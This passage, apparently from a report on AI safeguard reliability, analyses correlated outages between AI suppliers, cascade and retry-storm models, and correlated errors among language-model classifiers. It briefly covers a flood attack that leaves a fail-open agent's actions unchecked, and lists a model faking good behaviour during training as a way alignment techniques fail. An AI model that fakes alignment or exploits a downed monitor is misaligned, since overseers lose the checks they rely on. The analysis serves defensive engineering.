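| Record | If infrastructure was shared | If users moved to ChatGPT | If it was coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's errors by data centre | Concentrated in Memphis | No prediction | Concentrated elsewhere, or in Memphis with a fault of its own |
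| Power and network logs in Memphis | One fault just before Claude and Grok failed | No prediction | Separate faults, or none in Anthropic's building |
| ChatGPT traffic from 13:23 to 14:43 | No unusual rise | A sharp rise before the routing error | No unusual rise |
| Trigger of OpenAI's routing error | Loss of a supplier that the others also used | An automatic response to heavy traffic | An unrelated change or fault |

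### What a second supplier would have been worth

If the wholesaler's classifier had run on Claude Opus 5 with a backup on Grok, both would have been down from 13:30 to 16:16 UTC. An agent that failed open would have taken nearly 2,800 unchecked actions in that time.

Anthropic reports 99.5% availability for its API, the same as the wholesaler's original classifier. If Grok's availability is similar and the two services fail independently, both should be down at once for about 13 minutes a year. The joint outage on this one morning lasted longer than the total expected over 12 years. With a beta of 10%, the expected overlap is about four and a half hours a year, and an outage of this length would be unremarkable. One event is not enough to establish the value of beta, but it is good evidence that beta is above zero for this pair.

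A backup from Anthropic itself might have done better than one from its competitor. Sonnet 5 was not on Anthropic's list of models affected by the main outage, and its own incident that morning had ended before the main one began. If the list was complete, a classifier on Opus 5 with a backup on Sonnet 5 would have had at least one working model throughout.

Nobody could have relied on that in advance, because Anthropic's models share a login system, an API and much else. Still, the wholesaler would have been wrong to assume that systems from two companies would fail independently. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 had been public since May, so a careful buyer could have spotted a possible link between Claude and Grok. To find out whether that link mattered, the buyer would have had to ask Anthropic which models ran in Memphis and ask SpaceXAI what its buildings there shared.

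## Networks that depend on each other

Two systems that share no supplier, building or software can still go down together in a cascade. The wholesaler's classifier might need a login service, which needs a database, whose repair tools need the login service. Physicists have modelled loops like this as pairs of networks that depend on each other, and found that such a pair can absorb a lot of damage and then collapse completely after a little more.

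### A cascade through two small networks

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009), published in *Nature* the following year, sets out the basic model. A network consists of nodes joined by links, and a node's degree is the number of links it has. When enough nodes fail, the network breaks into separate clusters. In a large random network, at most one of these clusters, the giant component, contains a sizeable share of the nodes. In the model, nodes in the giant component work and all other nodes have failed.

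Networks are interdependent when nodes in each need nodes in another to work. In the basic model, every node has one partner in the other network, and if either partner fails, so does the other. In the paper's example, power stations need instructions from the computers that control them, and those computers need electricity from the stations.

Suppose eight power stations, numbered 1 to 8, are linked in a line in that order. Each station has a partner computer with the same number. The computers are linked differently: 1–3, 1–6, 2–4, 3–4, 4–7, 5–7 and 7–8. In networks this small, the largest cluster can stand in for the giant component. Then station 2 breaks down.

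| Step | What fails | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Station 2 | The original fault |
| 2 | Station 1 | Its only link was to station 2 |
| 3 | Computers 1 and 2 | Their stations have failed |
| 4 | Computer 6 | Its only link was to computer 1 |
| 5 | Station 6 | Its computer has failed |
| 6 | Stations 7 and 8 | The loss of station 6 cuts them off from stations 3, 4 and 5 |
| 7 | Computers 7 and 8 | Their stations have failed |
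| 8 | Computer 5 | Its only link was to computer 7 |
| 9 | Station 5 | Its computer has failed |

Only pairs 3 and 4 still work. If the two networks had not depended on each other, the fault would have disabled two stations and no computers. The cascade continues because the networks have different links, so a failure that does little damage in one can cut off part of the other.

### Why the collapse is sudden

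For large networks, a short calculation gives the final damage. Suppose both networks have random links and an average degree of *k*, and a fraction *p* of the nodes in one network survive the initial failure, along with their partners. Let μ be the share of all pairs that still work when the cascade ends.

A pair is still working at the end only if it survived the initial failure, which has probability *p*, and if each partner has at least one link to a working node in its own network. A node has *k* links on average, and a share μ of the nodes at the other end are working, so it has *k*μ links to working nodes on average. In a large random network this number follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of having none is e^(−*k*μ). The chance of having at least one is 1 − e^(−*k*μ), and both partners must meet this condition independently. Therefore

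μ = *p*(1 − e^(−*k*μ))².

The unknown μ appears on both sides because a node needs working neighbours, which need working neighbours themselves. Zero is always a solution. To find out when there is another, write *x* for *k*μ and rearrange:

*pk* = *x* / (1 − e^(−*x*))².

The right-hand side is very large when *x* is close to zero and also when *x* is large. Between these extremes it has a minimum of 2.4554, at *x* = 1.2564. If *pk* is below 2.4554, no positive value of *x* satisfies the equation, and μ must be zero. The networks therefore collapse when *p* falls below 2.4554/*k*. Just before that, a share 1.2564/*k* of the pairs still works, and all of it disappears at once. (The preprint's abstract prints 2.445, apparently a misprint, since its own equations give 2.4554.)

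A single network does not depend on another, so the denominator is no longer squared and the equation becomes *pk* = *x* / (1 − e^(−*x*)). As *x* shrinks to zero, the right-hand side falls smoothly towards 1, so the working share shrinks gradually and reaches zero at *p* = 1/*k*.

With an average degree of four, the single network lasts until 75% of its nodes have failed, while the pair collapses once the initial failure passes 38.6%.

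| Nodes that fail at first | Still working: one network | Still working: two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 50% | 40% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The two columns differ by only five points at 20%, so an operator who has seen the pair survive several moderate failures could easily think it is nearly as robust as a single network.

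A slight increase in the initial damage can be enough to cause total collapse, but the collapse can take a long time to unfold. With an initial failure of 40%, the model's equations give a cascade of 15 stages. The working share falls from 60% to 36% in the first four stages, to 27% over the next six, and to zero in the last five. Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020), in *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, suggest that operators could use the slow middle stretch to stop a cascade with few resources. Operators would first have to recognize that stretch, and a cascade that has slowed down looks much like one that is ending.

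A few nodes with very many links help keep a single network connected when failures are random. They help much less when networks depend on each other, because a well-connected node may have a partner with only one or two links, and it fails when the partner does. A classifier that runs in ten cloud regions has the same weakness if all ten need one small login service.

### Self-sufficient and reinforced nodes

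Real networks usually contain some nodes that can work without the other network, such as a server with its own generator. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) extended the model to include them. If enough nodes are self-sufficient, failures still pass back and forth between the networks, but each additional fault does only a little more damage. The share of working nodes can still fall to zero, but it falls gradually, so operators have some warning.

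The number of self-sufficient nodes needed depends on the average degree. Suppose the initial failure hits both networks equally, and the same share of nodes in each depends on the other. The collapse is then sudden only if that share exceeds

(1 + *k* − √(2*k* + 1)) / *k*.

For *k* = 4 this is (5 − 3)/4, or one half. Two such networks lose function gradually if at least half of the nodes in each are self-sufficient.

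In *Eradicating Catastrophic Collapse in Interdependent Networks via Reinforced Nodes*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2016) found a remedy that needs fewer backups. A reinforced node has a backup resource that keeps its whole cluster working after the cluster loses contact with the giant component. For example, one town with a satellite link might keep its neighbours online too. Nodes in the cluster still need working partners in the other network, so reinforcement doesn't remove the dependency.

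At full dependency, reinforcing 17.56% of the nodes in each network is enough to remove the sudden collapse, whatever the average degree. Weaker dependency requires much less. The paper's formula gives these figures for *k* = 4:

| Share of nodes that depend on the other network | Share to reinforce |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 65% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 6.9% |
| 100% | 17.6% |

Adding more networks raises the requirement. Three fully dependent networks need 35% of their nodes reinforced, and five need 55%.

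These figures are for nodes chosen at random. Valdez and colleagues report that making the best-connected nodes self-sufficient works considerably better.

But geography can undo the benefit of partial dependency. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) studied lattices, in which each node connects only to its nearest neighbours, and found a sudden collapse at every level of dependency above zero. A single lattice survives the random loss of up to 41% of its nodes, while two that fully depend on each other survive only 17%. That study let a node depend on any node in the other lattice, at any distance. Valdez and colleagues report that the collapse can be gradual again if every node depends on one close by.

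### The Italian blackout and the model's critics

On 28 September 2003, a blackout hit all of Italy. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) attributes it to the coupling between the power grid and the communication network that controlled it. The paper illustrates this with maps of the two networks in which every server depends on the nearest power station. When one station fails, four servers lose power. Three more servers then lose contact with the rest of the communication network, and more stations fail because they depended on the lost servers. The blackout eventually covers more than half of the system.

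The maps show a simulation of the real blackout, produced by running the model on Italy's networks. They illustrate how the blackout could have spread if the model's rules were right, so they are not independent evidence for those rules.

The rules fit power grids poorly. A station that is cut off from most of the grid can keep supplying its own area, and engineers sometimes split a grid into islands on purpose to stop a cascade. Valdez and colleagues, who include two of its creators, write that the model "cannot be directly applied" to a power grid and its control system. They describe the original example as only an illustration.

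Failures also spread differently in power grids. When a line fails, its power moves to other lines and may overload one hundreds of miles away. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues simulated this on a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014 preprint of a 2017 paper). They added a control centre that could detect overloaded lines through a communication network and cut supply or demand before the lines failed. Then they disabled 5% of the nodes at random and varied how many grid nodes were connected to the communication network.

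| Version | How failures pass between the networks | Effect of more connections |
|---|---|---|
| The physicists' model | A node and its partner fail together | More vulnerable |
| Ideal smart grid | Communication continues through power failures, for example on batteries | Less vulnerable |
| Non-ideal smart grid | A local power cut may also stop communication there | Less vulnerable |
| Vulnerable smart grid | As above, and lost communication immediately shuts down local generators and loads | More vulnerable |

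More connections helped in the two middle versions because the control centre stopped more overloads than lost communication caused. The physicists' model includes the harm a connection can cause but not the benefit it was built to provide. Korkali and colleagues consider the last version unrealistic for a well-designed grid because engineers try to prevent that kind of shutdown.

Sharing load can also help. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) reports that adding some links between two power grids cut one grid's chance of a large cascade by 70%, because the other grid could take its extra load, but adding too many links raised the risk again.

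Together these studies support the claim that coupling is dangerous when losing the connection immediately stops something that could otherwise have kept working. They also give good reason to doubt that coupling makes systems fragile in general. Korkali and colleagues recommend batteries for communication equipment and for traffic signals on important roads. Batteries in the signals would have prevented many of the requests for help that Waymo's cars sent during the San Francisco blackout.

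### How well the model fits AI safeguards

The 2020 review by Valdez and colleagues covers power grids, transport, the brain and social networks, but not AI systems. Applying the model to AI safeguards is therefore an analogy, and the wholesaler can't use the model's thresholds to work out how many failures its safeguards would survive.

The analogy is weakest on connectivity. A classifier needs a working server and a route to the agent, but it doesn't need to belong to a giant component of classifiers. Two classifiers in different countries can lose all contact with each other and still check their own customers' actions. The giant component rule fits shared data better. Many replicated databases reject changes on any group of servers cut off from the majority. If the wholesaler's list of suspended suppliers is in such a database, staff in a cut-off region can't add a fraudster to it, even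 though their own servers are running.

Random failure is also a poor model for outages that take out a whole failure domain. Valdez and colleagues describe spatial networks in which damage concentrated in one place spreads through the entire system once the damaged area exceeds a critical size. That size does not grow with the network, so a very large system can collapse after losing a tiny fraction of its nodes. Cloud regions may not behave this way, but the result shows why an average failure rate is a poor measure of the danger from a concentrated failure.

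Most safety dependencies run in one direction. The wholesaler's agent needs the classifier, which works without the agent. This removes most of the back-and-forth that drives the model's collapse. Parshani and colleagues considered a case in which every node in one network depends on a second network, but only some nodes in the second depend on the first, and the failure starts in the second. In that case, the loss is gradual if fewer than about 21% of the second network's nodes depend on the first. If agents were the first network and safeguards the second, most current arrangements would probably be well below that threshold.

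The exceptions tend to involve systems that engineers need for repairs. Cloudflare's engineers, for instance, had relied on the company's own security products to reach their repair tools. In December 2024, OpenAI had a four-hour outage after it deployed a new system for monitoring its servers. Willison's *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* quotes the company's explanation that thousands of machines made resource-intensive requests at the same time and overwhelmed the control plane, the software that manages its server clusters. Engineers normally remove a faulty service through the control plane, so an overload there makes it harder to remove the service causing it.

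An AWS outage in December 2021 affected the company's management console, authorization services and internal address system as well as its servers and databases. Some customers may therefore have lost the tools they would have used to work around it.

An AI agent could create a loop of this kind by taking on maintenance work. Suppose the wholesaler lets its agent manage cloud settings, and the classifier must approve every change. A bad setting then cuts off the classifier. The agent could correct the setting, but it fails closed, so it can't act until the classifier returns. A person needs a way to change the setting without going through the agent or the classifier.

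Whether a classifier fails open or closed also decides whether its outage spreads. If it fails closed, its loss stops a working agent, as in the vulnerable smart grid. If it fails open, the agent carries on, much as the grid does in the ideal version. But Korkali and colleagues measured how much electricity still reached customers. A similar measure for the wholesaler would be the number of completed purchases, and failing open would score better on it even though every action during the outage would go unchecked. To limit outages without allowing more unchecked actions, a self-sufficient agent needs its own safeguard.

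In the basic model, failed nodes never recover, but engineers usually restore AI services within hours. Valdez and colleagues describe a version in which failed pairs next to the giant component have some chance of repair at each stage. If that chance is above a critical value, the whole system recovers. Recovery therefore depends on whether repair is faster than the cascade, which operators can't tell from an availability figure alone. Models with recovery can also have two stable states under identical conditions, one mostly working and one mostly failed. A short shock can push such a system into the failed state, where it stays after the shock has passed.

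### Overloads that outlast their cause

Computer services can get stuck in this way when they suffer a metastable failure, which continues after its trigger has gone because the system's own behaviour keeps it going. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021) introduced the framework. Brooker (2021) quotes the paper's argument that the root cause is "the sustaining feedback loop, rather than the trigger", since many different triggers can start the same loop.

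The usual loop involves retries. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Senders repeat each unanswered request every four steps, so 20 overdue requests produce five retries per step, which fills the server's spare capacity. If more than 20 are overdue, the queue grows, and more requests become overdue and generate more retries. The server also wastes capacity on repeats of requests it has already answered.

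The simulated server recovered from a small surge in demand but not from a larger one. After the larger surge, demand returned to 30, well within the server's capacity, but the backlog kept growing and useful output collapsed. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes the same behaviour in a single server, whose useful work stays near zero long after the stress has ended.

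Retrying failed requests and answering every queued request are both sensible rules, but together they can keep a service down. Farahbakhsh and colleagues suggest making senders wait longer after each failed attempt, or having the server answer new requests before repeats, which avoids that delay.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) examines 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations, found by searching hundreds of public incident reports. They include at least four of AWS's 15 major outages in a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and the most common duration, where known, was four to ten hours. The reports were often vague, so the researchers had to use judgement to classify them, but such failures clearly happen in practice.

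Caches can also leave a service vulnerable. In an example from the same paper, a database can handle 300 requests a second. Engineers add a cache, a store of recent answers, which handles 90% of requests, so the two together can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at full load, the database receives ten times what it can handle. The wholesaler's supplier might save money by caching the classifier's verdicts on common stock queries. The supplier would then need to know whether the classifier could handle every query itself after a restart emptied the cache.

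AI agents can add to a retry storm because they often retry after a block. If the agent, its software and the supplier's gateway each make up to three attempts, one action can produce 27 requests to the classifier. An agent that waits for each answer before doing anything else limits the load, as Waymo's waiting cars did during the blackout.

A metastable failure greatly reduces the effort needed to attack an agent that fails open. A five-minute flood of requests would ordinarily let about 83 of the wholesaler's actions run unchecked. If the flood started a retry storm that lasted four hours, about 4,000 actions would run unchecked, even if the attacker stopped after the first five minutes. The classifier would still be running and might pass a heartbeat test throughout.

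Engineers usually restore an overloaded system by reducing its load. They refused or limited requests in over 55% of the incidents that Huang and colleagues studied. When a guardrail refuses a request, however, a safety check is missed. The supplier could reduce the harm by dropping checks on stock queries first and keeping those on payments. The wholesaler would have to label its requests by risk in advance, because an overloaded classifier has no spare capacity to sort them by risk.

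Unlike an ordinary overload, a metastable failure continues after its trigger is gone. An accidental routing change at OpenAI concentrated traffic on servers that couldn't handle it. Engineers reversed the change at 5:18 p.m., and service was back to normal about a minute later, so nothing else was sustaining the overload. During Cloudflare's recovery in November 2025, however, a backlog of logins overloaded its control panel after the main repair.

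Protective systems can also interrupt a recovery. OpenAI initially recovered from the network outage of 23 July 2026 at 11:16 a.m. Pacific time. The infrastructure provider's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic then caused a second wave of disruption, and OpenAI didn't fully recover until about 2:26 p.m. The defences may have mistaken returning traffic for an attack, though the company's summary doesn't give the reason.

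*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) shows how engineers can combine mathematical models, simulations and test services to predict when a service is vulnerable. Guardrail suppliers could do the same before an outage, using retry rules that match how agents behave.

### When displaced traffic overloads the next service

Failover, the automatic switch to a backup, can cause otherwise independent services to fail one after another. Suppose three suppliers run equally large classifiers, each at 70% of its capacity. One goes down, and its customers split evenly between the other two, raising demand on each to 105% of its capacity. If these two reject the excess, about one request in 21 fails. If the excess starts a retry storm, in which clients keep resending failed requests, a second supplier may go down, and demand on the last would reach 210% of its capacity.

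If one of *n* equal suppliers fails, the others can absorb its load only if each normally runs below (*n* − 1)/*n* of its capacity. That limit is 50% for two suppliers, 67% for three and 80% for five. Spare capacity costs money every day and is useful only occasionally, so suppliers have a reason to keep less of it than they would need to absorb a failure.

There is little public evidence that users displaced by one AI outage have caused another. Some people suspected this when ChatGPT failed on 3 September 2026, but OpenAI's routing error explains that failure at least as well. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* describes a Claude outage in March 2026, when a boycott was encouraging people to leave ChatGPT. Former ChatGPT users may plausibly have overloaded Claude, but they had left over several days and for political reasons. Software agents would arrive much faster,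 since thousands could switch suppliers within seconds of the same failure.

On 10 February 2026, demand exceeded the capacity of one group of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 servers. Staff refused some requests and moved capacity from elsewhere, but the service took 105 minutes to stabilize. Some of the borrowed capacity was incompatible, which briefly affected users of a cheaper plan.

The wholesaler's backup classifier may pass every test and still fail when the main supplier does, because a real outage could also send it traffic from the supplier's other customers, which the tests don't include. Before signing the contract, the wholesaler should ask how many of those customers have the same backup and whether any of the backup's capacity is reserved.

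## Whether different safeguards fail independently

A backup classifier with reserved capacity can keep the wholesaler's checks running through an outage. If it makes the same mistakes as the main classifier, it lets through only the frauds that the main classifier would have missed anyway. Shared mistakes matter more if the company runs both classifiers all the time so that each can catch what the other misses. If each classifier misses 17% of fraudulent payments and their errors are independent, only 2.9% get past both (0.17 × 0.17 ≈ 0.029). If their errors are identical, 17% still get through, and the second classifier adds nothing while the first is working.

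### Four kinds of diversity

Engineers try to prevent shared failures through diversity, which means building redundancy from components that differ in design, supplier, location or evidence.

| What differs | Example at the wholesaler | Against outages | Against errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Two classifiers with different software and base models | Helps if a bug or bad update would stop only one | Helps, but less than independence would |
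| Supplier | Classifiers from two companies | Helps unless the companies share infrastructure | Helps little if their models learned similar things |
| Location | One classifier running in two cloud regions | Helps with local faults | No help |
| Evidence | One check reads the invoice, another reads the company's own supplier records | Little help by itself | Helps most when one source is wrong |

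Running a classifier in several locations doesn't protect against its errors, because the same classifier gives the same wrong verdict in Frankfurt and in Virginia. In *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky point out that redundant channels in protective equipment generally guard against physical failures, but that a design fault repeated in all the channels can still disable them together.

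Identical copies protect against crashes better than this suggests. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites operating records from Tandem's fault-tolerant computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. The second copy survived 82% of the software failures, because many bugs cause a failure only when a program is in a particular state. A second copy of the wholesaler's classifier might therefore survive a bug that crashed the first, but it would still approve the same fraudulent invoice.

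Diversity of evidence is close to what engineers call functional diversity. An aircraft may have several instruments that estimate its speed from different physical principles, so one blocked sensor doesn't make them all wrong. At the wholesaler, the human reviewer who phones a supplier gets evidence that no classifier can get from the invoice, however good it is.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

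In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software extremely reliable through N-version programming. Several teams would write the same program separately, and a computer would run all the versions and use the majority output. The reliability calculations assumed that versions written independently would also fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a 1984 test of that assumption. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random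 inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted. A program failed a test if any of its 241 outputs differed.

Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others passed more than 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such inputs, and the observed number was 100 standard deviations higher. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

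The students made the same mistakes even though they studied at different universities. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one checked whether three points lay in a straight line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs.

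Even so, adding a second version greatly reduced failures. By the published counts, an average program failed on about 702 of the million inputs, and an average pair failed together on about 13. A system that needed only one of two programs to be right would therefore have failed about 54 times less often than a single program, compared with nearly 2,000 times less often if failures had been independent. Littlewood and colleagues report that majority votes among three programs were about ten times as reliable as single programs on average, although some trios were worse than some individual programs.

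Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small program and might not extend to others. Supporters of N-version programming still attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misstating what it had done. Airbus used diverse software in the A320 family, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that catch mistakes in the requirements.

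Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used the original specification and 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, 48 of which produced programs that passed the 200 tests. The programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had thought that ambiguity caused none of theirs. Majority votes among three programs again helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible trios never failed.

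### Why independent work produces shared errors

Programmers who never communicate can still fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, turned this idea into a formula. Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input *x*. Two versions written independently both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

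chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If two safeguards failed independently, the probability that both fail on an input would be the square of the average failure probability. The actual probability is higher by the variance in failure probability across inputs, so joint failures are more common than independence predicts unless every input is equally hard.

Suppose 80% of the frauds against the wholesaler are clumsy and 20% are skilful. Each classifier misses 5% of the clumsy ones and 65% of the skilful ones.

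| Type of fraud | Share of frauds | Missed by one classifier | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 80% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Skilful | 20% | 65% | 42.25% |
| All | 100% | 17% | 8.65% |

The squared average is 0.17² = 0.0289. The variance is 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.17)² + 0.2 × (0.65 − 0.17)² = 0.0576. They add up to 0.0865, which matches the table. If the classifiers failed independently, the second would cut the number of missed frauds to about a sixth. It only cuts the number roughly in half, because about 76% of the frauds that the first classifier misses are skilful ones, and the second misses 65% of those too.

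Majority voting can do even worse. With three such classifiers, a vote misses about 15% of frauds, only slightly fewer than one classifier alone. Adding more voters raises the miss rate, to nearly 20% for a very large panel. Such a panel would catch almost every clumsy fraud, but most of its members would be wrong about each skilful one. Eckhardt and Lee found that adding versions likewise makes a vote more likely to fail on any input that more than half of the versions get wrong. In a milder example of theirs, each version failed on one input in 5,000. If failures were independent, a vote among five versions would fail less than once in a billion inputs, but with a modest spread of difficulty, reaching that rate took 17 versions.

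An extension of the model that Littlewood and colleagues describe gives more reason for optimism. If two safeguards use different methods, different inputs can be hard for each, and the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which can be negative. Suppose the wholesaler's second safeguard reads supplier records instead of invoices. It misses 20% of the clumsy frauds but only 5% of the skilful ones, because even a well-written fake invoice doesn't match the account number on file. Overall it misses 17% of frauds, the same as the first safeguard, but the two together miss only 1.45%, about half of what they would miss if they failed independently.

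These numbers are invented, and a company can't directly measure how difficult each input is for a new system. But it can measure how often two safeguards fail together. The wholesaler could run both safeguards on a few hundred past frauds and count how many both miss.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Two classifiers built on language models are likely to share some errors, because their makers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and one with 71. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. On the larger one, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

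Models from the same company agreed on errors about two percentage points more often on the smaller leaderboard and seven points more often on the larger. Accuracy mattered at least as much. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on errors about 13 points more often. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate models would give the same answer when the key is wrong. But the pattern also appeared when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

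Newer tests also found correlated errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because a buyer may not know in advance which model will be best. Still, the vote often went to a plausible wrong answer, much as a panel of classifiers could approve a skilful fraud.

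Forecasting gives weaker evidence. On 568 questions about future events, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cited a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But two sensible forecasters who both give an event a 10% chance will both have a large error if it happens, even if neither made a mistake. The human figures came from an earlier study, so the gap between models and humans may be smaller than it looks.

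For the wholesaler, the most useful measurement is how often two models both accept something false. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this on 15 open models from five families, using thousands of true and false claims. They read each model's verdict from its written answer and from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. With one type of probe, errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs (8.9% against 9.8%), and with another type of probe it was slightly higher.

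Their formula explains why. If two checkers have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

both wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Lowering the correlation shrinks only the last term, while improving accuracy usually shrinks both terms. The table applies the formula to the wholesaler, whose first classifier misses 17% of frauds.

| Second classifier | Misses alone | Correlation | Both miss |
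|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 17% | 0.36 | 8.0% |
| Different family | 17% | 0.26 | 6.6% |
| Same family, half as many errors | 8.5% | 0.36 | 5.2% |

Here, a more accurate classifier from the same family works better than a less accurate one from a competitor. The earlier example with clumsy and skilful frauds corresponds to a correlation of 0.41, so it was only slightly more pessimistic than the measurements.

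Individual pairs of models varied widely around these averages. The share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the wholesaler should test the particular pair it plans to buy. Gorbett and colleagues also turned off step-by-step reasoning in the models that had it, and the best commercial models may do better. But they cite a 2026 finding by Kohli that nine leading models judging as a panel provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

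Better models can make a better pair even when their errors are more correlated. If improvement cuts each classifier's misses from 17% to 5% while the correlation rises from 0.36 to 0.6, the share that both miss falls from 8.0% to 3.1%. But the second classifier adds less than its buyers might expect.

### Alignment techniques that fail in the same conditions

The same question arises for alignment techniques, which are methods for making a model pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers often describe their plans as defence in depth, with several layers of protection that might each prevent a disaster. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) illustrate why correlated failures matter with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are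 perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so using ten techniques gives no more protection than using one.

The chance that all ten techniques fail together could easily be closer to the figure for fully correlated failures than to the figure for independent ones. Suppose each technique fails 10% of the time, and only a tenth of those failures come from one condition that defeats all ten (a beta factor of 10%). All ten then fail together about 1% of the time, a hundred million times as often as if their failures were independent.

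Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. The most common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer. They judged it vulnerable to five of the conditions:

- AI capabilities grow very far or very suddenly.
- A model learns early in training to fake good behaviour.
- Training on a narrow bad task makes the model misbehave broadly.
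- Judging a task turns out to be about as hard as doing it.
- Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations.

The other techniques share these weaknesses to very different degrees.

| Technique | How it works | Weaknesses shared with RLHF (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback | A model rates answers against written principles | 5 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 5 |
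| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | 4 |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and change internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker models, then trains a new model on the results | 1 or 2 |
| Scientist AI | A model explains and predicts without pursuing goals | 0 or 1 |

(The ranges cover entries that the paper marks as unclear or where its table and text disagree.)

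A developer that adds AI feedback to RLHF gets a second safeguard that may fail under all the same conditions as the first. Debate and representation engineering are a better pair on this analysis, because only the last condition in the list could make both fail. Scientist AI and iterated amplification share the fewest failure conditions with RLHF, but Dung and Mai expect them to be so expensive, or to reduce performance so much, that companies may not adopt them.

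Their table is based on argument rather than tests, and they call it exploratory. Two techniques with the same weakness don't always fail together, because each has only some chance of failing when that weakness is exposed. The table can therefore suggest which combinations are worth testing, but it can't be used to estimate the probability of disaster.

### Two rules for a pair of safeguards

A company that runs two safeguards has to decide what happens when they disagree. It can require both to approve an action, so that either one can block it, or it can let the action run if at least one approves.

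Protection systems in nuclear plants commonly let either of two channels shut down the reactor. Knight and Leveson describe a similar arrangement on Swedish railways around Gothenburg, where two programs controlled the signals and any disagreement turned them red. Both designs need a safe state to fall back on. A train can usually wait at a red signal, but stopping robotaxis whenever two programs disagreed would leave more of them standing in junctions.

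The next table compares the rules for the wholesaler, using the misses from the clumsy-and-skilful example. It assumes that each classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and that half of those false blocks are shared. The last two rows cover cases where one of two classifiers, or the only classifier, is down.

| | One classifier | Either may block | Both must block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds missed | 17% | 8.7% | 25.4% |
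| False blocks per hour | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| One is down, and silence counts as a block | Everything stops | Everything stops | The other decides alone |
| One is down, and silence counts as approval | Everything runs unchecked | The other decides alone | Everything runs unchecked |

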